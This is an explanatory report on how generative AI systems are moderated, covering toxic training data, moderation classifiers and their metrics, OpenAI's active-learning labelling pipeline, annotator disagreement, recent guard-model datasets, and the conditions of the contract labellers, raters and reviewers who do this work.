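# Content moderation for generative AI and the contract workers who label and review its data

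## How generative AI is moderated and where people do the work

A generative model is an AI system that produces text, images, audio or video (the output) in response to a user's request (the prompt). Content moderation for these systems means keeping harmful material out of both prompts and outputs, such as sexual images of children, calls for violence against an ethnic group, encouragement to self-harm, and working instructions for fraud. Software does most of this work, but it learned from examples that people had read and sorted, and people still check some of what it catches. People paid to label, write, rate or review data for AI systems are called data workers. Many never deal with the company whose chatbot they help to moderate, because they work through an outsourcing firm or a gig website.

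More than a billion people now use chatbots. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users in February 2026, and in September its maker, OpenAI, counted 1.2 billion weekly users in all. If even one user in ten thousand asked for something abusive in a given week, OpenAI alone would have to deal with 120,000 such people.

### Why a model produces harmful material

A language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text in a collection far too large for anyone to read. Developers measure these collections in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts their usual size between 200 billion and 20 trillion tokens and reports that much of the text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit's archive of more than 300 billion web pages that grows by 3 to 5 billion pages a month. The archive excludes pages that require a login,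 and so a lot of social media, but includes hate forums and pornography sites. More than 80% of the training text of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, came from Common Crawl, according to *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025).

Training makes a language model better at continuing racist forum threads as well as recipes, because nothing in the procedure marks the threads as unwanted. Image generators learn in a similar way from pictures and their captions, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that common training collections contain abusive and illegal material.

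*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) classed 4.1% of a million random Common Crawl pages as toxic, more than half of them for sexual content. If the sample is representative, that comes to some 12 billion pages. The study also sampled C4 and FineWeb, two collections whose makers had already filtered out pages with hateful or sexual keywords, and still classed 2.1% and 3.9% of pages as toxic. For hate speech, *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* cites an earlier estimate of 2% to 6% of Common Crawl pages, while Mendu and colleagues put hate and violence at 0.2%. Much of the gap is probably because the earlier estimate relied on keywords, which also catch news reports about hate crimes, while Mendu and colleagues put such reports in a separate class.

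They then tested what models do with this kind of text by giving six 2024 models the openings of about 10,000 passages to continue. These were base models, which had not yet been trained to refuse. About 12% of the continuations were toxic when the opening was harmless or only discussed a harmful topic. The figure was 76% for toxic openings, but this overstates what the models added because the labels covered the opening and continuation together.

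Some dangerous output does not come from a harmful page in the training data. A model that writes good code can also help someone attack a computer network, and *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a case where removing the ability would also remove what customers pay for.

### Classifiers, labels and errors

A moderation classifier is a program that scores how likely content is to break a rule. E-mail spam filters are a familiar example. A label is the category that a person or a model assigns to an item. Clicking "report spam" labels an e-mail as spam, and the filter learns from many such labels. A guard model is a classifier that is a language model and checks a chatbot's input or output.

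A taxonomy is a written list of the harm categories and severity levels that labellers and classifiers apply. Mendu and colleagues wrote one with five kinds of harm and three levels (safe, topical and toxic). For example, an encyclopedia article on the history of riots is topical, while a page that endorses terrorism is toxic. Two in-house experts, each with over five years' experience, labelled 491 web pages independently and then discussed the pages on which they differed. Their agreement was 0.77, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give, so experienced labellers using a careful taxonomy can still disagree.

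A threshold is the score above which the verdict triggers an action, such as blocking a message or sending it to a person. Lowering it catches more harmful content but also flags more harmless content. Some companies let customers choose the threshold. Google's cloud service for developers offers five blocking thresholds in each of four categories (hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit and dangerous content), according to *Beyond Training* (2026).

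Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful items that get flagged. On the experts' 491 pages, the best classifier that Mendu and colleagues built had a precision of 87% and a recall of 79%, so 13 of every 100 pages it flagged were not toxic, and it missed about one in five toxic pages. Lowering the score at which a classifier flags a page usually raises recall but reduces precision.

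Precision and recall also affect what reaches a human reviewer. In November 2026 OpenAI released an image classifier for child sexual abuse material, announced in its *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. OpenAI estimated that, on images uploaded by users, the new classifier would flag 48% fewer than its existing tool and find roughly as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). For example, if the old tool flagged 1,000 images, of which 200 were abusive, the new one would flag 520, still including about 200 abusive ones. Recall would stay about the same, while precision would rise from 20% to about 38%. A reviewer who opens every flagged image would have about half as many to open but would see about the same number of abusive ones.

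### The four places where companies intervene

Every safeguard sometimes fails, so developers combine several, a strategy that Bengio and colleagues call defence-in-depth. Companies that run their own models can intervene at four points.

Before training a model, developers can delete material from its training data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated filters that removed sexual content and sensitive personal data from the data for Beam, a language model. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) lists several other leading developers that have publicly mentioned filtering for harmful content. Most filters are crude. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) describes the usual ones as simple rules, such as blocking certain web addresses or explicit profanity, that remove only a small amount of material. More thorough filtering is expensive, and filters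 also make mistakes and can make the data worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that whether a text is harmful often depends on its context, and that the web contains a great many languages. People label samples of web pages so that developers can build and test filters, and the pages they see include pro-anorexia forums and guides to buying drugs. People label far fewer pages than models do. Mendu and colleagues, for example, had people label 491 pages and a model label three million.

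Next, developers train the model to refuse harmful requests. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies, such as a polite refusal to explain how to make a bomb. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's outputs and developers use the ratings to adjust the model. Bengio and colleagues point out that these ratings can be inconsistent or wrong. Beam's developers trained a separate model on safety data alone, then used it as one of two teachers for the model they released. In red-teaming, workers ask for harmful output to find where the model fails, and developers turn the failures into new training examples. Workers at this stage may write vile prompts, read the model's responses, and mark which of two answers is better.

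Raters also read what real users write. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT prompts, summarize what the user wants, and rate several possible replies. The project aims to improve answers and is separate from OpenAI's safety reviews. The contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI first runs a filter to remove personal information, but the company acknowledges that sensitive details can get through. Some of the users had asked ChatGPT not to share the conversation. Material can also be hard to look at without breaking any rule. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) describes how people must sort and annotate material before a model can learn to write an autopsy report.

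Once the product is running, classifiers score both prompts and outputs. Anthropic's classifiers can stop a reply, according to *Beyond Training*. OpenAI also gives outside developers a kit for checking inputs and outputs, but the developers have to write the rules. No person reviews the exchanges as they happen. Labellers did their work earlier, sorting prompts and outputs into the categories of the taxonomy. They had to sort many bad ones, because a classifier needs examples of the content it is meant to catch.

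The last step is the review of flagged cases. OpenAI's new image classifier gives each image a score that guides human reviewers, according to Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026). At fal, a company that hosts image and video models, reviewers opened the images and confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new abuse material. At invideo AI, another company that tested it, one flagged case in four led to a ban, but the two figures are not directly comparable because a ban is not the same as a confirmed violation. Reviewers may see a whole conversation, and their decisions can have consequences outside the chat. OpenAI referred more than 200 cases to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, who notes that the company gave no earlier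 figure for comparison. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the millions of ChatGPT messages it has to review.

| Stage | What a person does | What that person sees |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Labels sample pages or images to build and test a filter | Raw internet material, including pornography, hate and fraud guides |
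| Training the model to refuse | Writes prompts and replies, rates outputs, red-teams | Harmful prompts written on purpose, the model's answers, some real users' chats |
| Running classifiers on prompts and outputs | Labels the examples that train and test the classifier | Prompts and outputs sorted by type of harm |
| Reviewing flagged cases | Confirms or overturns the verdict; may ban or report the user | Real users' conversations and images that scored high |

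The last two stages work only where a company runs the model itself. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, and run it without a classifier or reviewer. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

### What came from social media and what is new

Social networks were the first to work this way, paying people, often through contractors in countries such as India and the Philippines, to decide whether each post could stay. Each decision labels a post, and a few years of these labels make a training set. Moderators soon worked alongside automated tools. Du and Okolo (2025), in *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South*, mention the Washington Post's ModBot, launched in 2017, and a free toxicity scorer from Google's Jigsaw unit.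 They also link the moderators' work to depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress. OpenAI later turned to the same kind of labour, using outsourced workers in Kenya to make ChatGPT less toxic, as Perrigo (2023) revealed in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*.

Older moderation tools are only partly suited to generative AI. Jigsaw's Perspective scorer works best on short comments. When Mendu and colleagues ran it on whole web pages, split into 500-character pieces and with a threshold of 0.4, its precision was 80% but its recall was only 51%. Hashing compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images, so it can't match a picture that a generator has just made. This makes a classifier for unfamiliar images especially important.

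The bigger change is in who writes the harmful material. Users write it on a social network, but with generative AI the model may generate it, or a worker may write it on instruction because the training set needs an example. Other users can also report a bad post on a social network, while nobody else is in a chat to report a bad answer.

Some workers now look at such material without moderating it. *Humans Are Reading Copilot Prompts* (Cox, 2026) reports that contractors compared edits that Microsoft's chatbot Copilot had made to photos uploaded by users. Many of the requests sexualised the woman in the photo, and the faces were uncensored. Other prompts contained pro-anorexia content. The contractors were asked to choose the better edit and told to trust their gut. Unlike social media moderators, who can remove such pictures, they were not asked to consider whether Copilot should have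 made them.

### Two kinds of data worker, and no good count

Some data workers are employees of a business process outsourcing (BPO) firm, which supplies labellers and reviewers to a client. The firm is their employer, even if the client sets the rules. Others find tasks on a gig platform, a website or app that treats them as independent contractors. For *An AI job boom?*, Yang (2026) has so far interviewed ten such workers in China and Australia. They have no formal contract. The platform classes them as "users", calls on them when a task fits, and forbids them to disclose what they see. They often cannot tell which company the work is for.

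Employees of outsourcing firms may not know either, and the line between the two arrangements can blur. According to Du and Okolo, Kenyan labellers on the platform Remotasks did not know that it belonged to Scale AI, which supplies data to large technology companies. The workforce is not limited to poorer countries. Koebler's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (2026) reports that Kenyans still do much of the training and moderation work, but Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) also describes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, recent graduates with advanced degrees, and people who do the work alongside full-time jobs.

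Nobody has a reliable count of the people who label and review data for generative AI. Du and Okolo cite a World Bank estimate of 150 to 430 million data labourers, but that range covers all online gig work, including translation and graphic design, so it is of little use for estimating AI data work. Counting platform accounts would not give a reliable total either, since one person can hold several. Press reports give partial figures of at least hundreds of contractors on Copilot and thousands at OpenAI, only some of whom read users' prompts. The companies could publish better information but mostly choose not to. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and found that 15 of them, about 8%, mentioned data and moderation labour at all, even counting vague mentions. Outside researchers can test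 a model for bias or harmful content when its report is thin, but only the developer can disclose how many labellers worked on it, in which countries and on which tasks.

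## How a moderation classifier learns from human labels

Large AI companies have published little about how people label the data for their classifiers. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which OpenAI published before it released ChatGPT, gives the most detailed account. It describes how the company built the text classifier it offered outside developers for checking prompts and outputs. People write a taxonomy and label a first batch of texts, and the company trains a classifier on that batch. The classifier then helps choose which texts people label next, and the cycle repeats. OpenAI has since replaced that classifier, but newer systems still use many of the same steps.

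### The rules and the first examples

The taxonomy has five main categories: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. The first three have severity levels. S3 is sexual content involving minors, S2 depicts sexual acts that would be illegal in real life, S1 is erotic content that depicts nothing illegal, and S0 is harmless text about sex, such as medical advice. In the hate category, H2 is a threat or call for violence against a group, H1 is a derogatory stereotype, and H0 covers neutral mentions of a group and hate speech quoted in order to comment on it. In the violence category, V2 is extremely graphic violence, V1 is a threat or support for violence, and V0 is a neutral description of violence.

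The levels separate statements with very different consequences, such as a call to kill the members of an ethnic group and a claim that they are dishonest. They also reduce disagreement, because awkward cases have their own level. Without S0, a labeller reading a page about contraception would have to decide whether "sexual" applies. Some choices remain arbitrary, such as counting "I will kill you" as violence, although a reader might not object to it in a novel.

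Public datasets had almost nothing on self-harm or graphic violence, so the team wrote templates and used GPT-3 to generate examples. A template for self-harm specified the method, the narrator's age and sex, the type of text (such as a forum post), the quality of the writing and a word that had to appear. It also ruled out the phrase "self-harm", presumably so that the classifier would not simply learn to spot it. The team labelled the examples and used them to train both the first classifier and the labellers.

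The classifier is a small GPT model whose last layer the team replaced with eight separate outputs. Five give the probability that a text belongs to each main category, and three do the same for S3, H2 and V2. Training adjusts the model to reduce a number called the loss, which measures how far its scores are from the labels. Markov and colleagues do not write out their classification loss, but the standard choice for a set of separate yes/no answers is binary cross-entropy:

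$$L_c=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{c=1}^{8}\left[y_{ic}\log p_{ic}+(1-y_{ic})\log(1-p_{ic})\right]$$

Here $N$ is the number of texts, $y_{ic}$ is 1 if the labeller put text $i$ in category $c$ and 0 otherwise, and $p_{ic}$ is the classifier's score. If the label is 1, the loss is about 0.11 for a score of 0.9 and 2.3 for a score of 0.1. The formula treats every label as true. When a labeller marks a real threat as harmless and the classifier correctly scores it 0.9, the loss is also 2.3, and training lowers the score towards the mistaken label.

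### Choosing which texts people read

Most of what users type is harmless. In OpenAI's sample of prompts, only 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hate with threats. At that rate, people would have to read about 2.5 million random prompts to find 1,000 involving self-harm.

OpenAI uses its current classifier to help choose which texts people label, a method called active learning. The team draws a large random sample of user traffic, masks personal information and has the classifier score every text. It then picks three groups for labelling. Some texts are chosen at random, so that part of the data still resembles ordinary traffic. Others score above a threshold in some category and are probably harmful. The rest score closest to 0.5, where the classifier's predictions are least certain. The team adjusts the mix with weights based on the square root of how common each kind of text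 is, so a kind that is 100 times as common as another gets only 10 times the weight.

To measure the benefit of active learning, the team ran the same procedure twice, once using active learning to choose which texts people would label and once choosing them at random. Each run began with 6,000 labelled public examples and had three rounds of training and labelling. In each round the classifier scored 500,000 texts from real traffic, and people labelled about 2,000 of them.

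| Category | Share of randomly chosen texts | Share of texts chosen by active learning |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% |
| Sexual content involving minors (S3) | 0.24% | 2.42% |
| Hate | 0.17% | 3.09% |
| Hate with threats or calls for violence (H2) | 0.03% | 0.67% |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% |
| Extremely graphic violence (V2) | 0.25% | 4.27% |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% |
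| None of these | 96.57% | 59.54% |

The largest gain, 22-fold, was for hate with threats. The classifier also improved more in every category than the one trained on random texts, with up to tenfold improvement in rare categories.

Active learning also exposes labellers to more harmful texts. Suppose a labeller reads 150 texts a shift. If 4 in every 10,000 texts involve self-harm, they would see one about every 17 shifts. Active learning made self-harm texts about 20 times as common in the experiment, and the same increase here would bring the rate to about 82 in every 10,000, or more than one a shift. At the experiment's own rates, a labeller would read about 5 harmful texts of any kind a shift from a random queue and about 60 from an active learning queue. Texts with sexual content involving minors would go from one every three shifts to three or four every shift.

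These numbers are illustrative and assume that every labeller gets the same mix. A company could instead give all the sexual content to one group, whose queue would then be worse. But any method that is good at finding harmful examples will concentrate the worst material in labellers' queues.

Active learning reduces the amount of harmless text people read to find harmful examples, but does not by itself increase the total amount of harmful text they read. At the rates in the table, collecting 1,000 self-harm texts takes about 7,400 shifts with random selection and 360 with active learning, and people read all 1,000 either way. Total exposure to harmful text rises if the company keeps the same number of labellers at work and collects more harmful examples, as the experiment did.

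Public datasets were not a good substitute for labelling OpenAI's own traffic, where texts were usually much longer than the tweets and Wikipedia comments in academic collections. The team compared classifiers by AUPRC, the area under the curve that plots precision against recall at every threshold. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that guesses scores roughly the share of harmful texts in the test. After training on about 90,000 public texts, the classifier scored 0.06 for self-harm on real traffic. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised that to 0.09, and adding 60,000 labelled texts from OpenAI's own traffic raised it to 0.62.

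The team also tried to make public data more useful by adding a second term to the loss:

$$L=L_c+\lambda L_d,\qquad L_d=\left|\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{public}}\,f_d(f_z(x))-\mathbb{E}_{\text{traffic}}\,f_d(f_z(x))\,\right|$$

In this formula, $f_z(x)$ is the classifier's internal representation of a text $x$, and $f_d$ is a small extra network trained to give public texts and user texts different values. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, so $L_d$ is large when the average values for the two sources are far apart. The classifier is trained to make $L_d$ small, which pushes it towards features that both sources share. With $\lambda$ set to 0.01, this raised the self-harm score from 0.06 to 0.28 when the team had labels only for public texts. Once the team had labelled its own traffic, the method raised the score only from 0.62 to 0.63. The method only partly made up for missing labels, since 0.28 is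 still far below 0.62.

### Checking the labels

Labellers who have to rely on their own judgement label inconsistently, and inconsistent labels make the classifier harder to train. OpenAI therefore held regular calibration sessions to review ambiguous texts and cases where the outside labellers disagreed with its own auditors. After each session, it rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and more borderline examples.

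Auditors then checked the labels. Accuracy, the share of labels that are correct, is a poor test when harm is rare. Someone who marked every prompt as harmless would be right about self-harm 99.96% of the time. For each category, auditors instead took 10 texts that labellers had marked as harmful and 10 that the classifier had scored above 50%. Checking the marked texts shows how often labellers condemned something harmless, and checking the high-scoring ones shows what they missed. The team summarised the result with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

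$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}=\frac{2TP}{2TP+FP+FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of harmful texts that the labeller marked correctly, $FP$ the number of harmless texts that the labeller marked as harmful, and $FN$ the number of harmful texts that the labeller missed, taking the auditor's verdict as the truth. Suppose an audit of 20 texts finds 15 correct harmful labels, 2 false alarms and 3 misses. Precision is 15/17, recall is 15/18, and F1 is 30/35, or about 0.86. If the labeller had missed one more harmful text, F1 would have fallen to 0.82. A single audit is therefore a rough measurement, though it can show which category is going wrong and which labellers need retraining. An audit is also unlikely to include a harmful text that both the labeller and the classifier overlooked.

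Some wrong labels still get through. To find them, the team periodically splits the training data in half, trains a separate model on each half, and has each model score the other half. It flags every text where the model and the label disagree, and auditors check a random sample. If more than 30% of the labels they check are wrong, people label all the flagged texts again.

A classifier can learn false patterns even from correctly labeled examples. The phrase "all immigrants" appeared in 21 training examples, 17 of them hateful, and the classifier came to treat the phrase itself as hate. An earlier version also classified "black women" as hateful with high confidence. Markov and colleagues responded by adding 69,000 examples built from templates such as "[subject] is selfish", in which the subject was sometimes a group of people and sometimes an object like a black blanket. The area under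 the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) for hate rose from 0.42 to 0.55, but they acknowledge that the word "gay" may still raise the hate score and "her" the sexual-content score.

### When labellers disagree

The simplest way to compare two labellers is to count how often they agree, but this flatters them when most texts are harmless. Suppose two people each mark 10 of 100 texts as harmful, and 5 of their choices are the same. They agree on 90 texts, the 5 that both marked and the 85 that neither did. Two people who marked 10 texts each at random would already agree on about 82, because $0.1\times0.1+0.9\times0.9=0.82$. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

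$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.90-0.82}{1-0.82}\approx0.44$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The two people agreed on only 5 of the 15 texts that either of them marked, so a kappa of 0.44 describes their agreement more fairly than 90% does.

Careful labellers with clear rules can do much better. In *Guarding with Judgment*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked people whether a guard model should allow a request and its image, or a proposed answer, or should instead add a warning, ask for more information, or refuse. For example, a warning is right when a user asks the way to the elevator and attaches a photo that shows a fire. Two labellers from a group of five judged each case independently. They agreed on 85.5% of 27,819 cases, with a kappa of 0.755, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 41%.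 In disputed cases, a lead adjudicator and a model each proposed a label, and three labellers who had not worked on the case voted without knowing who had proposed which.

Agreement is lower when the texts are hard. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) relabelled prompts from WildGuardMix, a public dataset used to train guard models. Its training labels did not come from people, according to Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) in *Aegis2.0*. The team kept prompts whose average score from three classifiers was between 0.35 and 0.65. Six students then labelled 1,275 of them without seeing the original labels, taking a median of 57 seconds per label. Their safe-or-harmful labels differed from the dataset's for 27.5% of the prompts, with about 15% changing from safe to harmful and 12% from harmful to safe.

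The team chose prompts that were likely to cause trouble, so it doesn't follow that 27.5% of WildGuardMix is wrong. The students were not a perfect standard either, with a kappa of only 0.55 on prompts that more than one of them labelled. To check whether the new labels were better, Ferrao and colleagues trained a guard model on each set, with everything else the same. The average F1 on outside tests was 0.800 with the old labels and 0.811 with the new ones, which suggests that the students' labels were slightly better.

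The result matters for active learning, which selects texts that score near 0.5 for people to label. If OpenAI's uncertain texts resembled these prompts, labellers were least consistent on the examples the company had chosen to improve the classifier.

It is less clear how many labels would change in an ordinary dataset if different people labelled it. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that pairs of language models gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of the items in BeaverTails, a public dataset labelled by people. From this it estimates that 3,000 to 6,000 of the dataset's labels could change. Nobody relabelled the data to check, and the estimate relies on earlier findings that people disagree with each other more than models do.

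The usual remedy for disagreement between labelers is to ask several people and take a majority vote. In *BabelSafe* (2026), a safety test in 13 language settings, ten people judged each sampled response. Individuals matched the dataset's label 72.6% of the time, and the majority matched it 82.7%, even with ties counted as failures. The dataset's labels came from a model, so a match does not prove that the majority was right, but the vote removed some of the individual variation.

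A majority vote can also discard the labels of a minority who correctly noticed something the others missed. Markov and colleagues acknowledge this about their own method, and cite a 2016 study in which feminist and anti-racist activists systematically disagreed with crowd workers about hate speech. They also warn that unweighted majority votes may suppress the views of marginalised people in decisions that affect them. The team designed its instructions to leave labellers as little room for personal judgement as possible, which makes labels more consistent but gives whoever writes the instructions more influence.

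*Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) trains a Polish classifier on the share of raters who objected to each text, which preserves their disagreement. More than 1,500 volunteers gave over 60,000 ratings to 6,885 texts, or seven to eight ratings per text. If 66% of raters called a text hateful, its label is 0.66 instead of 1. The loss is the same binary cross-entropy as above, and with $y=0.66$ it is lowest when the classifier's score is also 0.66. The score therefore estimates the share of people who would object, and each company that uses the classifier can decide how large that share must be to block a text.

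Wróbel and colleagues report no kappa or similar measure of agreement, because they think such measures are based on the assumption that every text has one correct label. I doubt this is a good reason to leave the figure out.

A low kappa can also come from vague instructions or careless labellers, which OpenAI's calibration sessions addressed. The results still show where people's views differ most. The larger of the two Polish models had an F1 of 0.92 for sexual content and 0.88 for self-harm, but only 0.67 for hate.

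Some critics object to yes/no labels. *Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 16 queer participants examined four kinds of AI system. The four who examined data labelling said that a choice between "harmful" and "not harmful" oversimplifies material whose meaning depends on its culture, and they wanted labels with several dimensions. They gave the examples of drag performances and discussions of queer health, which labellers unfamiliar with queer culture may mark as harmful while passing the heterosexual equivalent. These views come from four people after a 30-minute exercise, and the workshop did not measure how often such mistakes happen. OpenAI's S0 level would cover a text on queer health, but only if the labeller recognised it as health information.

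### Human labels in recent guard models

Developers of guard models now often have other language models assign most of the labels, and use people to check the results or settle disagreements. IBM was already moving toward this in 2024. According to *Granite Guardian* (2024), people at an outside supplier, DataForce, labelled 7,000 pairs of prompts and responses. IBM then trained a model on those labels and used it to label examples that no person had looked at.

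The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a training set of over 1.19 million examples, some labelled by people and others synthetic. Several Qwen models voted on the labels, with a small set of human-labelled examples as a reference. The resulting labels reached an F1 score above 0.9 against human labels.

The team also added a "controversial" label for cases that depend on context or on a company's policy. It trained one strict and one lenient model on half of the data, ran both on the other half, and gave the label to examples on which they disagreed. Customers can treat controversial cases as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On prompts from an earlier version of NVIDIA's Aegis dataset, the largest Qwen guard had an F1 of 91 in strict mode and 76 in loose mode. On OpenAI's public moderation test, it scored 69 in strict mode and 81 in loose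 mode. The guard was the same, so much of the difference between datasets must come from how strictly each one's labellers judged what was unsafe.

Ghosh and colleagues at NVIDIA employed 12 labellers, who made 86,736 annotations for Aegis2.0, a dataset of 34,248 examples. Each item they labelled got at least three annotations, and the labellers agreed about 74% of the time. They could mark an ambiguous case as "Needs Caution". They labelled whole conversations, and a conversation can be unsafe because of the prompt even when the chatbot refused. Three language models therefore classified the response as harmful or not in each conversation that people had marked unsafe.

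A label on the prompt alone is weak evidence of whether the exchange caused harm. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) examined 41,944 pairs of prompts and responses from seven models and found that at least 93% of responses to malicious prompts were safe. One model labelled all the pairs, and two people, who differed in how strict they were, checked 1,050 of them.

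Human checks are sometimes small. For *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026), a doctoral student and an undergraduate each reviewed 128 examples and agreed with almost every label. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of 58,928 prompts for a guard model that covers finance, medicine and law. Three language models labelled the specialist material, and people with banking experience checked the 964 financial items in the test set. Their agreement with the models' labels (kappa) was 0.89 for prompts and 0.98 for responses. These reviewers were co-authors of the study and corrected existing labels instead of labelling from scratch, which probably raised the agreement. No medical or legal experts checked the other two subjects.

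Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) give one of the fuller recent descriptions of a labelling workforce in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*. They combined 32,460 examples from nine public datasets and relabelled them under a single taxonomy of 15 harms. Three models from different companies labelled each example first. The team accepted the label for the 20,133 examples where all three models agreed on both the verdict and the categories, and people decided the remaining 12,327.

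A data service company supplied the labellers, a stable group of 20 to 30 long-term workers from several regions, more than 80% of whom had at least a bachelor's degree. They trained on the taxonomy, did trial work and had to pass an exam. The researchers reviewed the first batch of 200 conversations themselves and sent back work with too many errors, and random checks followed every day. Many examples were difficult to classify, since 35% of the unsafe ones belonged to more than one category. A weakness of this arrangement is that no person sees an example on which all three models make the same mistake. The labellers instead spend their time on the cases where the models disagree most.

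| Dataset | Size | What people labelled | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosh and colleagues | 34,248 examples | 86,736 annotations by 12 labellers | About 7,200 |
| Choi and colleagues | 58,928 prompts | 964 financial test items, checked by several of the researchers | Not reported |
| Wróbel and colleagues | 6,885 texts | Over 60,000 ratings by more than 1,500 volunteers | About 40 |
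| Mo and colleagues | 32,460 examples | 12,327 disputed examples, settled by 20 to 30 labellers | About 400 to 600, if one person settled each |
| Ferrao and colleagues | 1,275 prompts | 1,724 annotations by 6 students | About 290 |
| He and colleagues | 27,819 cases | Every case, by 2 of 5 labellers | About 11,000 |

Projects of similar size can spread the work differently, as the averages show. These averages do not measure how disturbing the work was, because the share of harmful material varies and a label may take a few seconds or several minutes.

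These are mostly research datasets, and a classifier trained on them can fail on material from elsewhere. Mo and colleagues tested this by keeping two of their nine sources out of training. After further training on the other seven, the largest Qwen guard had an F1 of 91 for detecting unsafe examples from those sources but only 37 on the two left out. The other guards also did worse on the two left out, though their scores fell less. OpenAI found the same weakness in public data in 2022. This weakness gives companies a reason to keep labelling their own users' texts.

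OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (June 2026) describes the company's current moderation model, which checks images as well as text and covers 13 categories. The training process still combines de-identified user data, synthetic examples, expert labelling and active learning. The document does not give the number of labels or labellers.

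## Who reviews flagged conversations and generated material

Even with a good classifier, companies need people for many tasks. Some write harmful prompts to find out where a chatbot fails, and some rate or correct its ordinary answers. Others tag the pictures, video and sound that users and models produce, or read the conversations that a filter has flagged. Far more people seem to rate answers than read flagged conversations. OpenAI's improvement projects can include more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document obtained by Cox (*People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, 2026). In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI calls the people who review threats of violence "a small team".

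### Writing bad prompts and rating answers

Red-teamers write dangerous requests in ways that might get a model to comply. Unlike social media moderators, who read what strangers have written, they have to imagine the harm themselves. *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*, an October 2025 article by Rojas for the news agency AFP, reports that workers suing Scale AI in the United States said they had to converse with a chatbot about how to poison or murder someone and how to commit suicide.

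Rating usually involves milder material. The Project Lily contractors, who rate ChatGPT's replies to real prompts, choose their tasks from a dashboard. Their instructions are meant to make ChatGPT flatter users less and avoid presenting itself as a person. Cox reports that the guide tells contractors to escalate any task with potential safety concerns, so raters sometimes catch what the filters missed.

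OpenAI's 2022 sample had about 4 self-harm prompts in every 10,000. If the rate were the same today, a rater who read 50 prompts a day would see one about every 50 working days, and a team of 300 would see about six a day in total.

Other contractors check the raters, mainly to catch those who use chatbots to do their work. Cox quotes instructions that forbid these checkers from using AI detectors, which the document calls unreliable, or any other AI tool, including Grammarly and machine translation. They look for repeated words, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast work, and must not tell a rater what made them suspect AI use. Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, a company that recruits people to train AI. Mercor told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit the use of language models on projects and that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

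These checks may not catch a careless rater. One contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox about choosing ratings at random or deliberately picking the worst answer, and doubted that it made much difference. If one rater in ten did this when choosing between two answers, and everyone else chose correctly, random picks would make about 5% of all choices wrong and sabotage 10%. Careful labellers disagree more often than that. The two in He and colleagues' study differed on 14.5% of cases, so a company that looked only at disagreement could easily mistake sabotage for an honest difference of opinion.

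Google's raters do similar work on its Gemini chatbot. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) says that reviewers judge whether responses were low-quality, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. A Guardian report, reproduced by the sociologist Casilli in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, places these raters in a middle layer between the annotators in Nairobi or Bogotá and the engineers in California. Google responds to complaints about conditions by saying that its suppliers employ the raters. When Rojas asked about one supplier, GlobalLogic, a Google spokesman said that GlobalLogic was responsible for its workers' conditions, though Google says it imposes a code of conduct and carries out audits.

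### Tagging pictures and sound at xAI

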